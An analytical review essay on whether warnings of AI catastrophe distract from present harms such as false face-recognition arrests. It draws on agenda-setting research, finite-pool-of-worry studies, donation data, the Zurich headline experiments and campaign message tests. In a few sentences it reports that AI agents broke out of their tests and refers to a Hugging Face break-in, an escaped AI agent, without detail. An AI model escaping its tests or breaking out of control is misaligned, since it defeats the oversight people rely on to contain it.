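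A better argument for putting catastrophe first compares what each kind of work can achieve. A campaign that lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 would save 80,000 lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. Few campaigns against present harm can match that figure. But it is very hard to know whether a given campaign lowers the chance of extinction by that much, leaves it unchanged or raises it, whereas a lawyer who gets an innocent person out of jail knows what the work achieved. People who trust such estimates will tend to be persuaded that talk of present harm distracts from catastrophe, while those who distrust them will object that an estimate nobody can check could be used to outweigh any real injury.

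The reverse charge, that talk of present harm distracts from catastrophe, needs the same evidence as the original, namely that one concern displaces the other. Newsom's veto of the catastrophe bill supports it a little, because one of his reasons was worry about other, more ordinary AI risks. But he also said the bill could burden California's AI companies in a competitive global market, and it is hard to know how much each reason counted.

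Some people in the AI safety community also complain that being linked with other campaigns has hurt them. They say many American politicians came to associate the word "safety" with campaigns about bias and misinformation that the politicians disliked, and stopped listening before anyone could explain the danger of losing control of AI. If so, the harm came from a shared reputation rather than a shortage of attention. AI ethics could be hurt in the same way if extinction warnings came to look foolish.

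Others in that community say the relation is lopsided, because a halt to frontier development would also slow some present harms, while fixing biased software might only reassure people that it was safe to continue development. But a halt would do nothing about software already in use, so Florida's police, for example, could keep their face recognition program.

### A dispute about the size of the risks

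Both charges rest on an unstated judgement, because people call a shift of attention a distraction only when they think the new object matters less than the old one. Nobody would say that a fire alarm distracts from a lecture if the building is on fire. Critics therefore have to show both that talk of catastrophe takes attention from present harm and that catastrophe doesn't deserve that attention.

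This suggests that the two camps mostly disagree about how large the risks are. Hardly anyone would complain about the headlines if everyone accepted that AI had a better than one in ten chance of killing all humans within a few decades. If the chance were known to be negligible, the subject would deserve no place in policy, even if it took up little attention. Bender's position fits this explanation. In a 2025 book with the sociologist Alex Hanna, reviewed by Scroll.in, she argues that people who promise a paradise from AI and people who predict doom share an almost religious faith in what the technology can do. Someone who thinks the machines are mostly hype will see any time spent on their future powers as wasted, whatever studies of newspaper coverage find.

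The diagnosis implies that the two sides should argue about the probability and scale of each kind of harm rather than about distraction. That would probably help, since so much of the quarrel is each side insisting that its own subject is the serious one. But the diagnosis doesn't fit everyone. Mollick accepts that an apocalypse is worth worrying about and still thinks the focus on it is taking attention away from the debate about jobs. Whittaker's complaint is about who has to be in danger before the powerful act, and agreement on the odds wouldn't answer it. Even two people who agreed on every probability could disagree about whether front-page coverage of extinction leaves the victims of a false match worse off, because that depends on how public attention works.

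## Is public attention zero-sum on other issues?

Sociologists were studying how problems compete for attention long before the quarrel about AI. In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) asked why some harmful situations become famous while equally harmful ones stay obscure. They argue that people press their problems in public arenas, such as newspapers, legislatures, courts and charities, and that each arena has a limited "carrying capacity". A newspaper has only so many columns, and a committee can hold only so many days of hearings. The number of problems the public recognises therefore depends more on the room in these arenas than on how much is going wrong in the world.

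Hudson's *Celebrity status* quotes a summary of the resulting hierarchy, in which a few problems have celebrity status, a larger number keep some attention because activists and professionals work at it, and most stay on the margins. Success in one arena helps in the others, since reporters cover hearings and legislators read the papers. A problem can therefore gain attention quickly once it is established in one arena, but it then needs a steady supply of drama to stay at the top.

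Hilgartner and Bosk described two kinds of competition. Unrelated problems, such as housing and crime, compete for attention, and people also compete to define a single problem. Road deaths, for example, can be blamed on drunk drivers or on badly designed cars. Catastrophic risk and present algorithmic harm could compete in the second way, as rival accounts of what is wrong with AI.

### Competition in the polls

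Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, turned the idea that public attention is zero-sum into a model and tested it. Traditional media had limited space for news. An American network newscast of the time had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the *New York Times* usually carried seven or eight. Cable channels and newsletters had added a great deal of material, but Zhu doubted that people could pay attention to more issues as a result. Even when surveys let people name as many important issues as they liked, the average person listed no more than four or five.

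Let *P* be the percentage of the public who call one issue, such as the federal budget deficit, the country's most important problem, and let *Q* be the percentage who name a rival issue, such as a war. Let *M* be the number of news stories about the deficit and *N* the number about the war. In Zhu's model, the change in *P* from one week to the next is

Δ*P* = *b* × *M* × *Q* − *c* × *N* × *P*

where everything on the right comes from the week before, and *b* and *c* measure how persuasive the stories are. The first term is recruitment, the people whom deficit stories win over from the war. The second is defection, the people whom war stories win over from the deficit. With more than one rival, the model adds up these terms for all of them.

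Suppose 20% of the public name the deficit and 30% name the war, and each story converts 1% of the people who name the other issue, so *b* and *c* are both 0.01. After a week with 10 deficit stories and 5 war stories, the deficit gains 0.01 × 10 × 30 = 3 points and loses 0.01 × 5 × 20 = 1 point, ending at 22%. The model has no term for people who start to care about the deficit without giving up another issue.

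Zhu applied the model to the deficit, the Gulf War and the recession, the three issues that Americans named most often between June 1990 and April 1991. The data came from 48 weeks of front pages and evening newscasts and from 16 national polls. If attention is zero-sum, news about each issue should draw people away from each of the other two, for six predictions in all.

Two of the six predictions clearly came true. News about the deficit shifted public attention from the war to the deficit, and news about the war shifted it back with almost equal strength (coefficients of 0.53 and 0.47). The war gained attention after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and again as American forces built up in the Gulf, while the deficit gained attention around the federal government shutdown that October.

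The results for the recession were different. News about the deficit or the war increased the number of people who named the recession, probably because reporters kept speculating about the damage to the economy. Recession news seemed to draw people away from the other two issues, but the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Zhu counts these two effects as competition and so reports that four of the six relationships fit the theory, but only two do if the imprecise estimates are excluded.

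There are other reasons for caution. Zhu had only 16 polls for 48 weeks, and filled the gaps by drawing straight lines between them. The three issues accounted for only 40% of answers, and the model assumes that nobody moved to or from the remaining 60%. Some of the competition also comes from the survey question, because each person names a single most important problem and the percentages have to add up to 100. Zhu accepted that the zero-sum rule has exceptions, and cited research by James Hertog and colleagues in which news coverage of AIDS, cancer or sexually transmitted diseases either had no effect on the other two issues or reinforced them.

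In 1995, Maxwell McCombs and Zhu used four decades of Gallup polls, starting in 1954, to test whether the capacity of the public agenda had grown as people became better educated. They distinguished capacity (how many issues are on the agenda) from diversity (how evenly people spread their attention over them) and volatility (how fast issues come and go), as *Measuring the Volatility of the Political agenda* (Camargo, John and colleagues, 2021) defines these terms. They found no real growth in capacity, but attention had become more evenly spread and issues were passing through faster.

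The diversity of the public agenda can grow without any new issues. Camargo and colleagues measure it with the "effective number of issues", which is 2 raised to the power of the agenda's entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. If one issue gets half of all attention and two others get a quarter each, the entropy is 1.5 and the effective number is about 2.8. If all three get a third each, the effective number is 3. A public that was focused on one issue can therefore come to follow several, with fewer people following each.

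The finding on volatility has not held up well. Jill Edy and Patrick Meirick later updated the work and confirmed that the agenda had become more diverse, but found little change in how quickly issues came and went. McCombs and Zhu had borrowed their measure from medicine, where it tracks how long patients survive after a diagnosis, but issues often return to the agenda after dropping off it.

In *Consensus without focus*, Meirick and Edy (2019) also argue against treating the news as a contest that one issue wins. News can give people shared concerns about problems outside their own experience, which broadens the public agenda. Few readers will spend a night in jail because of a false face match, so a campaign about such arrests depends on news coverage to make people care about them.

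*Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (Peng and Zhu, 2022) analyses the longest series so far, Gallup polls from 1958 to 2020, and finds that issues in the United States mainly compete for public attention. The balance between competition and cooperation stayed the same throughout, so neither cable television nor the internet seems to have changed it. However, issues about material security were more likely to compete, while issues about "postmaterialist" values, such as rights and self-expression, were more likely to rise and fall together. AI raises both kinds of issue, since lost jobs and human extinction threaten people's security, while surveillance and discrimination are mostly about rights.

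### The finite pool of worry

All of these polls measure salience rather than concern. A person who stops naming the deficit when war breaks out may be just as worried about it as before. In the 1990s the psychologist Elke Weber proposed that worry itself is limited, so that a new fear reduces worry about old ones. This idea is now known as the "finite pool of worry". Weber used it to explain why concern about the environment fluctuates, and it seemed to fit the recession of 2008, when doubts about climate change grew.

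COVID-19 was a much better test because it was sudden, frightening and had little to do with the climate. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, after three months of lockdown. If people had a finite pool of worry, climate change should have seemed less serious to them the second time.

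Concern about climate change hardly fell. Answers did not change significantly on three of four questions about how serious climate change was. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. This is an effect size of 0.09, or less than a tenth of the typical spread between respondents. Belief that climate change was real and man-made rose slightly, with effects no larger than 0.08. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% of respondents chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

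The same people were probably talking about climate change much less, even though their beliefs about its seriousness had not changed. Evensen and colleagues also analyzed about 124 million tweets from Britain. The share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic took hold to 0.064% between March and August 2020.

The survey had no comparison group that lived through those 14 months without a pandemic. Climate strikes, Australian wildfires and a British commitment to net-zero emissions in the same period could have raised worry about the climate while the virus reduced it. Evensen and colleagues think this unlikely, because respondents who had heard of such events did not change their views any more than the others did. They suggest instead that climate change had become a permanent part of many people's pool of worry since 2008. A newer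 concern might be easier to displace, which matters for AI because few people have worried about it for long.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, tested worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China. As worry about COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. A poster on the same project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), reports data from about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. The team surveyed people in six cities between December 2019 and August 2020, as well as a representative American sample.

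The supplement to the preprint, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention*, shows that some of these effects were small. When daily COVID-19 cases rose, people in the six cities thought slightly less about the climate but worried slightly more about it. A hundredfold rise in cases was associated with an increase in climate worry of less than a tenth of a point. People also thought less about terrorism, but their worry about it did not measurably change. Worry about jobs and the economy rose several times as much as worry about the climate, which is unsurprising in a lockdown.

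Among the 5,059 people in the American sample, each extra point of worry about COVID-19 went with about half a point more worry about climate change. Some people worry about everything, and they would produce this pattern even if worry about one problem never spread to another. When an individual's worry about COVID-19 rose over time, that person's worry about climate change tended to rise too, which is better evidence that worry spreads. Sisco and colleagues found that this was partly, but not entirely, because people saw the two problems as related. In all three countries, people who were more worried about the virus also gave more support to climate policies.

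Some researchers read the evidence the other way. Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, found fewer tweets about the climate when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher, which they took as support for the finite pool. But the number of tweets measures attention rather than worry, so their result agrees with that of Sisco and colleagues. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) poses a more serious challenge. It found less fear and anxiety in climate tweets when COVID-19 surged, even after controlling for news coverage, hurricanes and elections. The effect was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years. People may have felt less worried about the climate, or the most anxious ones may have been tweeting about the virus instead.

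War may reduce worry about the climate more than disease did. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (2025), a review of research on young people, cites evidence that this worry falls during armed conflicts, though it calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed. That seems a fair summary of the research on worry, but the results for attention are much more consistent. When a bigger scare comes along, a campaign will therefore probably lose news coverage before it loses public sympathy.

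### Whether new causes take money from old ones

The view that causes can grow together should be hardest to defend for donations. Economists have tested this view by studying disasters, which create new needs that no charity planned for.

Tatyana Deryugina and Benjamin Marx (2021), in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, combined American tax records with the dates and paths of deadly tornadoes. They looked at areas more than 20 miles from a tornado's path, where people had suffered no damage but could still send help. Households there gave over $1 million more for each person the tornado killed. If they had merely redirected their usual gifts, charities based in those areas should have lost income. Deryugina and Marx found no such loss, and their margin of error rules out a loss of more than about 16 cents for each extra dollar given.

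In *Lift and Shift*, Kimberley Scharf, Sarah Smith and Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm (2022) studied how donors respond to major disaster appeals. The appeals increased total giving and changed when people gave to other charities, but did not reduce giving to those charities overall. A charity that compared its income in the month of an appeal with the month before could easily mistake this change in timing for a lasting gain or loss.

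Both results are about households that respond to sudden, visible suffering, and most of those households could afford to give more than they usually do. The results may not carry over to foundations with fixed budgets or to either AI concern. Someone who gives $50 after seeing a flattened town on the news can picture what the money is for, which is harder with an audit of hiring software or research on controlling future machines. Still, the studies are good evidence against assuming that every dollar for one cause must come from another.

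### The radical flank effect

The competing issues discussed so far have mostly been unrelated, but activists within one movement also affect each other. Sociologists call the influence of a movement's extreme wing on support for its moderates the radical flank effect. Extremists can make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or make the whole movement look irrational. In the 1980s, Herbert Haines found that donations to moderate American civil rights groups had risen as more militant groups became prominent in the 1960s.

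*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, 2022) reports two online tests of the effect with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and the other on climate change. Participants read the same description of a moderate group, but different descriptions of another group in the same movement. When the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more and supported them more. A radical agenda did not have this effect.

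Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024), in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, looked for the effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. A polling company questioned 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more conventional organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to show larger increases. The gain was modest, and the study had no comparison group that the protests could not have reached. A United Nations climate summit that month could also have raised support for Friends of the Earth by itself.

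A radical group can raise support for related moderate groups, but it may lose support itself. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protest, such as blocking traffic or damaging property, made people less willing to support the movement that carried it out.

People who warn of extinction are probably not acting as a radical flank to the more moderate anti-discrimination campaigners in a wider movement to regulate AI. Their demands are more radical, since a ban on superintelligence goes much further than a rule about police line-ups. But in the experiments radical demands had no effect without radical tactics, and the campaign on catastrophe has mostly relied on open letters, lobbying and lawful marches. Its best-known voices include prize-winning scientists and the heads of large companies, whom most people don't see as extremists.

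The comparison also depends on a shared goal. Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth both want less oil, so a driver who is angry at Just Stop Oil can still support the cause through Friends of the Earth. The two AI camps often want different laws, and some critics think the laws favoured by the catastrophe camp would do harm. Talk of bans may make a modest rule on facial recognition look reasonable to legislators, but the climate experiments are weak evidence for that.

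### When issues compete and when one lifts another

Issues compete most clearly when they need the same fixed slot, such as a newspaper's lead story or the one answer allowed on a survey question. Household giving shows no such limit, and how much people worry shows at most a weak one.

Two issues also have to draw on the same people's attention to compete. National polls can hide whether they do, because an average doesn't show whose priorities changed. *From Public to Publics* (Cavari and Freedman, 2019) criticizes research that relies on national totals for this reason, and compares the priorities of different groups in the United States and Israel. If the people who follow false arrests are Black residents of Detroit and the people who follow extinction risk are software engineers in San Francisco, concern about one can rise without affecting concern about the other.

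Those separate audiences may still appeal to the same decision-maker. The political scientist Robert Eyestone, quoted by Zhu, observed that politicians often prefer to deal with one problem at a time. A senator whose constituents include both audiences may take up only one AI bill in a session.

Concern about one issue is more likely to raise concern about another when people put both in the same category and attention to that category can still grow. News about the Gulf War raised concern about the recession because both were partly about the economy. Attention to AI can still grow because few voters put it near the top of their lists, but it will no longer be able to if AI becomes one of the country's main worries.

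Attention to one issue doesn't spread to another just because they share a category. War news drew attention to the recession because reporters kept explaining what a war would cost, but recession news had no comparable effect on attention to the war. Similarly, a front-page story about an escaped AI agent is more likely to help people like Robert Dillon if the reporter, or a campaigner they call, mentions that the police already trust software that makes mistakes.

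## Do warnings of catastrophe make people worry less about present harm?

COVID-19 hardly reduced worry about the climate, but that may be a poor guide to AI, because both fears about AI concern the same technology. A warning of extinction could make a biased hiring program look trivial, or it could make people warier of all AI.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people worry less about present harm. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Most of the results support the title's claim, but one doesn't fit it, and the experiments cover only part of what critics mean by distraction.

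### The Zurich experiments

Hoes and Gilardi ran the first experiment in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. Nobody could take part twice.

Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines, along with the opening text of each article. One set portrayed AI as a potential catastrophe for humanity, another dealt with harm to society today, and the third praised what AI could do. The fourth group, the control, read no headlines. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that all three sets would have the same kind of prose.

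Participants then rated catastrophic harm, present harm and benefits on up to three measures:

- capability: how likely is AI to cause this, or to be capable of causing it?
- likelihood: how likely is this to happen within the next ten years?
- impact: how significant would this be if it did happen?

In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked only about capability. They then realised that the question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so they asked about likelihood and impact separately in the second experiment and about all three in the third. The table shows how the ratings of people who read the catastrophe headlines differed from those of people who read nothing.

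| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Difference | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause catastrophe | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
| Capability to cause catastrophe | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | under 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause catastrophe | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause present harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
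| Capability to cause present harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause present harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | under 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

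P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted figure allows for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold that many tests would produce three or four false positives on average even if the headlines had no effect.

The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scales. They also seem to have made AI look more capable of present harm. This second effect was almost two-thirds as large as the effect on catastrophe in the first experiment, where it held after the adjustment, and about half as large in the third, where it did not. This is weak evidence that reading about machines escaping human control makes people slightly more willing to believe that AI also causes present harm.

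Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing present harm than catastrophe, and that present harm was more likely. If warnings of catastrophe distracted people from present harm, ratings of present harm would fall. These ratings were high enough to have plenty of room to fall, so the upper limit of the scale can't be hiding a distraction effect.

### The result that fits distraction best

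Critics can cite one result in the table, from the second experiment. People who read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harm 0.42 points lower than people who read none. The distraction hypothesis predicts this if a biased algorithm seems minor compared with human extinction. The adjusted P value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but the difference is too small to justify dismissing the result.

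The third experiment is a better reason for doubt. It used the same question and found a rise of 0.11 points. The P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the true effect on those participants was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. A fall of 0.42 is well outside that range.

However, the second and third experiments differed in two ways that might matter. In the second, each person rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of risk, while in the third they rated all of them. Half of the people in the second were British, while everyone in the third was American. The average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.15 points, so a small effect remains possible.

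Even the second experiment gives only mixed evidence of distraction, because the same headlines that lowered the perceived impact of present harm seemed to make it look more likely. Someone who would otherwise have rated present harm 7 out of 10 for both likelihood and impact would, after seeing the headlines, rate it 7.36 for likelihood and 6.58 for impact. The product of the two ratings, a crude measure of how much the risk matters, would fall from 49 to 48.4.

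Impact is also a strange thing to ask people to rate. Participants in the third experiment rated the impact of existential risks about as high as that of immediate ones. Nothing could have a larger impact on humanity than its extinction, so they can't have taken the question literally. They may have rated how much each outcome troubled them, or found extinction too unreal to rate. A shift of less than half a point on such a scale is hard to interpret in either direction.

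### Five headlines and a newspaper

Hoes and Gilardi write about concern and worry, but their three main measures are all beliefs about AI. A person can be sure that AI will spread misinformation in the next ten years without worrying about it. In the first two experiments, they also asked participants to rank the risks, which is a harder test because one risk can rise only if another falls. They report that ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses stayed at the top even among people who had read about catastrophe. They also invited people to sign a petition for responsible AI, but the article's main analysis doesn't include the signatures. The article also doesn't give a coefficient for the reverse effect, whether headlines about present harm make people less worried about catastrophe.

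The control group read nothing, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a story about catastrophe replaces one about present harm. Suppose that stories about present harm raise readers' concern about it by 0.3 points and stories about catastrophe raise it by 0.1. If an editor drops a story about a false arrest to make room for one about extinction, readers end up 0.2 points less concerned about present harm than they would have been, even though the extinction story slightly raised their concern. This matters because critics also complain about which stories people get to see, not only about how people react to them.

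Participants also had to read the headlines they were given, while newspaper readers can skip them. They answered in the same sitting, so nobody knows whether the effects lasted even a day or what a year of such headlines would do. No group read both kinds of headline, so the results can't be used to estimate whether the two messages reinforce each other.

Hoes describes the result more cautiously than the article's title does. In a University of Zurich announcement, she says that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) seem right to think that the experiments are evidence against the idea that warnings of catastrophe distract individuals from present harm, but leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators'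 attention.

The date of the experiments also matters. In early 2024, most people had heard about AI catastrophe only as speculation. By September 2026, AI agents had broken out of their tests, and almost one in four Britons told the polling firm Opinium that warnings about the threat to humanity had made them use AI less or give it up, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. A warning that people believe might displace other worries more than one they dismiss, or it might do more to damage the reputation of AI as a whole. Hoes and Gilardi's data can't show which, and nobody seems to have repeated their experiments since the Hugging Face break-in.

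### Longer warnings

An experiment from the first half of 2026 gave people much more to read. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found little or no immediate effect. To check that reading could change people's minds, they gave a separate group excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic and other large-scale dangers from AI. This group included 97 Americans after the researchers excluded people who failed a reading test.

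Those 97 viewed AI's effect on society more negatively after reading, and were less confident that testing could make AI safe. Hou and colleagues measure the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The answers about society were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had really shifted than if they had not. The answers about safety testing were about 37 times more probable.

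Views on AI replacing human workers hardly changed. The questions covered whether AI would match doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, whether people would prefer it to them, and whether it would replace experts and human contact more generally. The data were seven times more probable if views had not changed than if they had. The evidence was inconclusive even on loss of human control, which is much closer to the subject of the articles.

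People thus came away with a worse opinion of AI in general, but their view of one specific threat stayed much the same. This partly supports the idea that a scare about catastrophe makes people warier of the whole technology, and there is no sign that the scare made the threat to jobs look smaller. But predicting that AI will match doctors is different from worrying about it, and some people welcome the prospect. Hou and colleagues compared this group only with its own earlier answers, and they asked different questions about loss of control and safety testing before and after, so some of the shift might come from the wording.

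A talk can also change the views of its audience, at least when people have chosen to attend. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a talk at Harvard in March 2026. The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

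The talk had the most effect on newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. There was no control group, and an audience with a starting estimate of 50% is not typical. Kestin and Soares also didn't ask about present harm, so their survey can't show whether the people who raised their estimates stopped caring about it. It does suggest that people who have not yet made up their minds about AI would be the most open to distraction, if it happens.

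### From worry to action

Campaigns need people to act on their worry, but polls of worry are a poor guide to whether they will. Majorities tell pollsters that they are concerned about AI and want stronger regulation, but few join a campaign or put pressure on a politician. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal from the British research group Social Change Lab, calls this the "mobilization gap".

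In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for the messages most likely to close this gap. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They then surveyed 1,063 American adults on 20 and 21 October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the strongest and the weakest reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

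Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. People more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive, and existential risk scored lowest. It ranked last or second-to-last in most groups of respondents, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

Because this method forces people to choose between messages, it is good at ranking them but can't measure how well any of them works. A message scores low when people prefer the others, so one theme would have come last whether all 18 messages were effective or none were. Respondents also judged what would move them without having to act on it.

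Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message can sharply lower a theme's average. Mental health did badly largely because of one message, in which a user describes AI as a good therapist that left them doubting what was real. The other two averaged about zero, meaning people chose them as best and worst about equally often. Better-written messages might also have raised the score for existential risk, though probably not enough to catch up with jobs.

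Weapons of mass destruction got a middling score, and an AI-assisted attack that kills millions is a catastrophe by most definitions, so the test doesn't show that people ignore all large-scale danger. Trump voters and the oldest respondents responded most strongly to the weapons threat. People may find it easier to imagine a weapon than a machine that takes over.

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute people's relatively low concern about extinction to three habits of mind. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and take little interest in dangers they can't connect with their own lives. All three are well known in psychology, but the researchers concede that nobody has directly shown that these habits explain reactions to AI.

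The authors are hardly neutral, but only some of their interests align with the result. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public awareness of AI's risks, one for the campaign agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want to find that such warnings fail with everyone else. That makes the result more credible. But the test also supports a strategy that the Seismic Foundation promotes.

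That strategy is to begin with harms people see in their own lives and use the resulting pressure to win general rules, such as independent audits and testing before release, that would also help against catastrophe. Others who fear extinction give the same advice. They point out that the largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction, drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, while a petition against a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures. Signing a petition takes far less effort than joining a march, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in support. The same people often favour warning politicians about extinction, because the campaign group ControlAI has used such warnings to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back safety measures in public.

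Social Change Lab has since run the experiment it proposed, a randomised trial of 11 arguments on 3,467 people, and describes it in *The data center fight is going global* (Waging Nonviolence, 2026). Extinction again came last. The argument that most increased people's willingness to act was about AI's effect on the environment, a theme that Trippenbach and colleagues had left out. Job losses, which had come first in their test, scored 58 on the lab's index, compared with 100 for environmental harm and 14 for extinction. Anger was more strongly associated with willingness to act than fear or anxiety was.

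The two studies agree about extinction but disagree about jobs. One reason may be that Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed Americans, while the lab's participants were British. Another possible reason comes from the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues ran, where people cared a great deal about work but seldom saw losing a job to AI as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A theme can therefore beat others in a message test without getting many people to a meeting. Building a data centre, by contrast, requires a political decision, because a council whose members live nearby must grant planning permission.

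The lab has interests as well. Its funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, according to Manifund, and that fund has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups that organise around data centres and AI. The funding doesn't discredit a randomised trial with a result as lopsided as 100 to 14, but it is a reason to want another team to repeat the trial. Markus Ostarek, who led the study of Just Stop Oil's effect on Friends of the Earth, directs the lab's research.

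If warnings of extinction seldom move people to act, they probably don't draw many volunteers away from campaigns on present harm or bring many to them. Some people who are angry about present harm say they would never join a movement about extinction, because they think its arguments are wrong and help AI companies sell their products. A joint campaign that led with extinction could lose these people's support.

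The advice to lead with nearby harm may not help the AI ethics community much, because the harms that do well in these tests are mostly not the ones it is known for. Trippenbach and colleagues tested no messages on surveillance, discrimination or misinformation. They found that bias and misinformation worry one well-educated, politically active group of AI users, but they say that stories of AI bias, like those of extinction, may seem abstract. Their messages on inequality, probably the closest to anti-discrimination groups' concerns, did poorly except among people aged 25 to 34. A campaign that chose its subjects by poll might discuss children and electricity bills but never mention Robert Dillon's arrest.

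### Both warnings in one script

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports the nearest thing to a test of the two messages together. It describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, one in late July 2026 and one in August. In a dial test, participants listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each passage. The researchers thought they would need to win people over with present concerns before bringing up catastrophe.

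In the first round, the script supported its warnings of catastrophe by citing the AI executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the researchers replaced the executives with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had looked like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to conservatives as well as liberals.

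The version that worked best started with jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy. It then covered the break-in, people using AI to cause a catastrophe or seize power, and AI itself as a threat, and ended with a list of new rules. According to Engagious, this order worked with men and women of both ideologies.

That result fits the view that the two concerns reinforce each other, but it far from proves it. Everyone in the second round heard about both present harm and catastrophe, so we can't tell how either message would have done alone. The researchers also didn't test the reverse order. They had changed other parts of the script between rounds, including an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and Engagious does not report the number of participants. A proper test would need the four groups required to measure complementarity, and preferably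 two versions of the combined script in opposite orders.

In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Frightening people about extinction may therefore add little support for those policies, although it could still make supporters care more.

The six policies were government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting, a "kill switch" for emergencies, tighter export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more local say over data centres. Only the last directly addresses a present problem from the script's opening. A listener who responded to the lines about jobs or privacy would find no specific remedy for either.

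## Has news and public attention moved from one concern to the other?

Experiments show how people react to a warning they have read, but not how often people come across such warnings or whether the warnings displace stories about present harm. The best evidence on those questions comes from the spring of 2023 and September 2026, when talk of extinction suddenly became much more common.

### The surge of 2023

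In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. Over the next eleven weeks, the open letter calling for a pause appeared, Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *Time* for AI development to be shut down, Hinton left Google, and the one-sentence statement on extinction came out.

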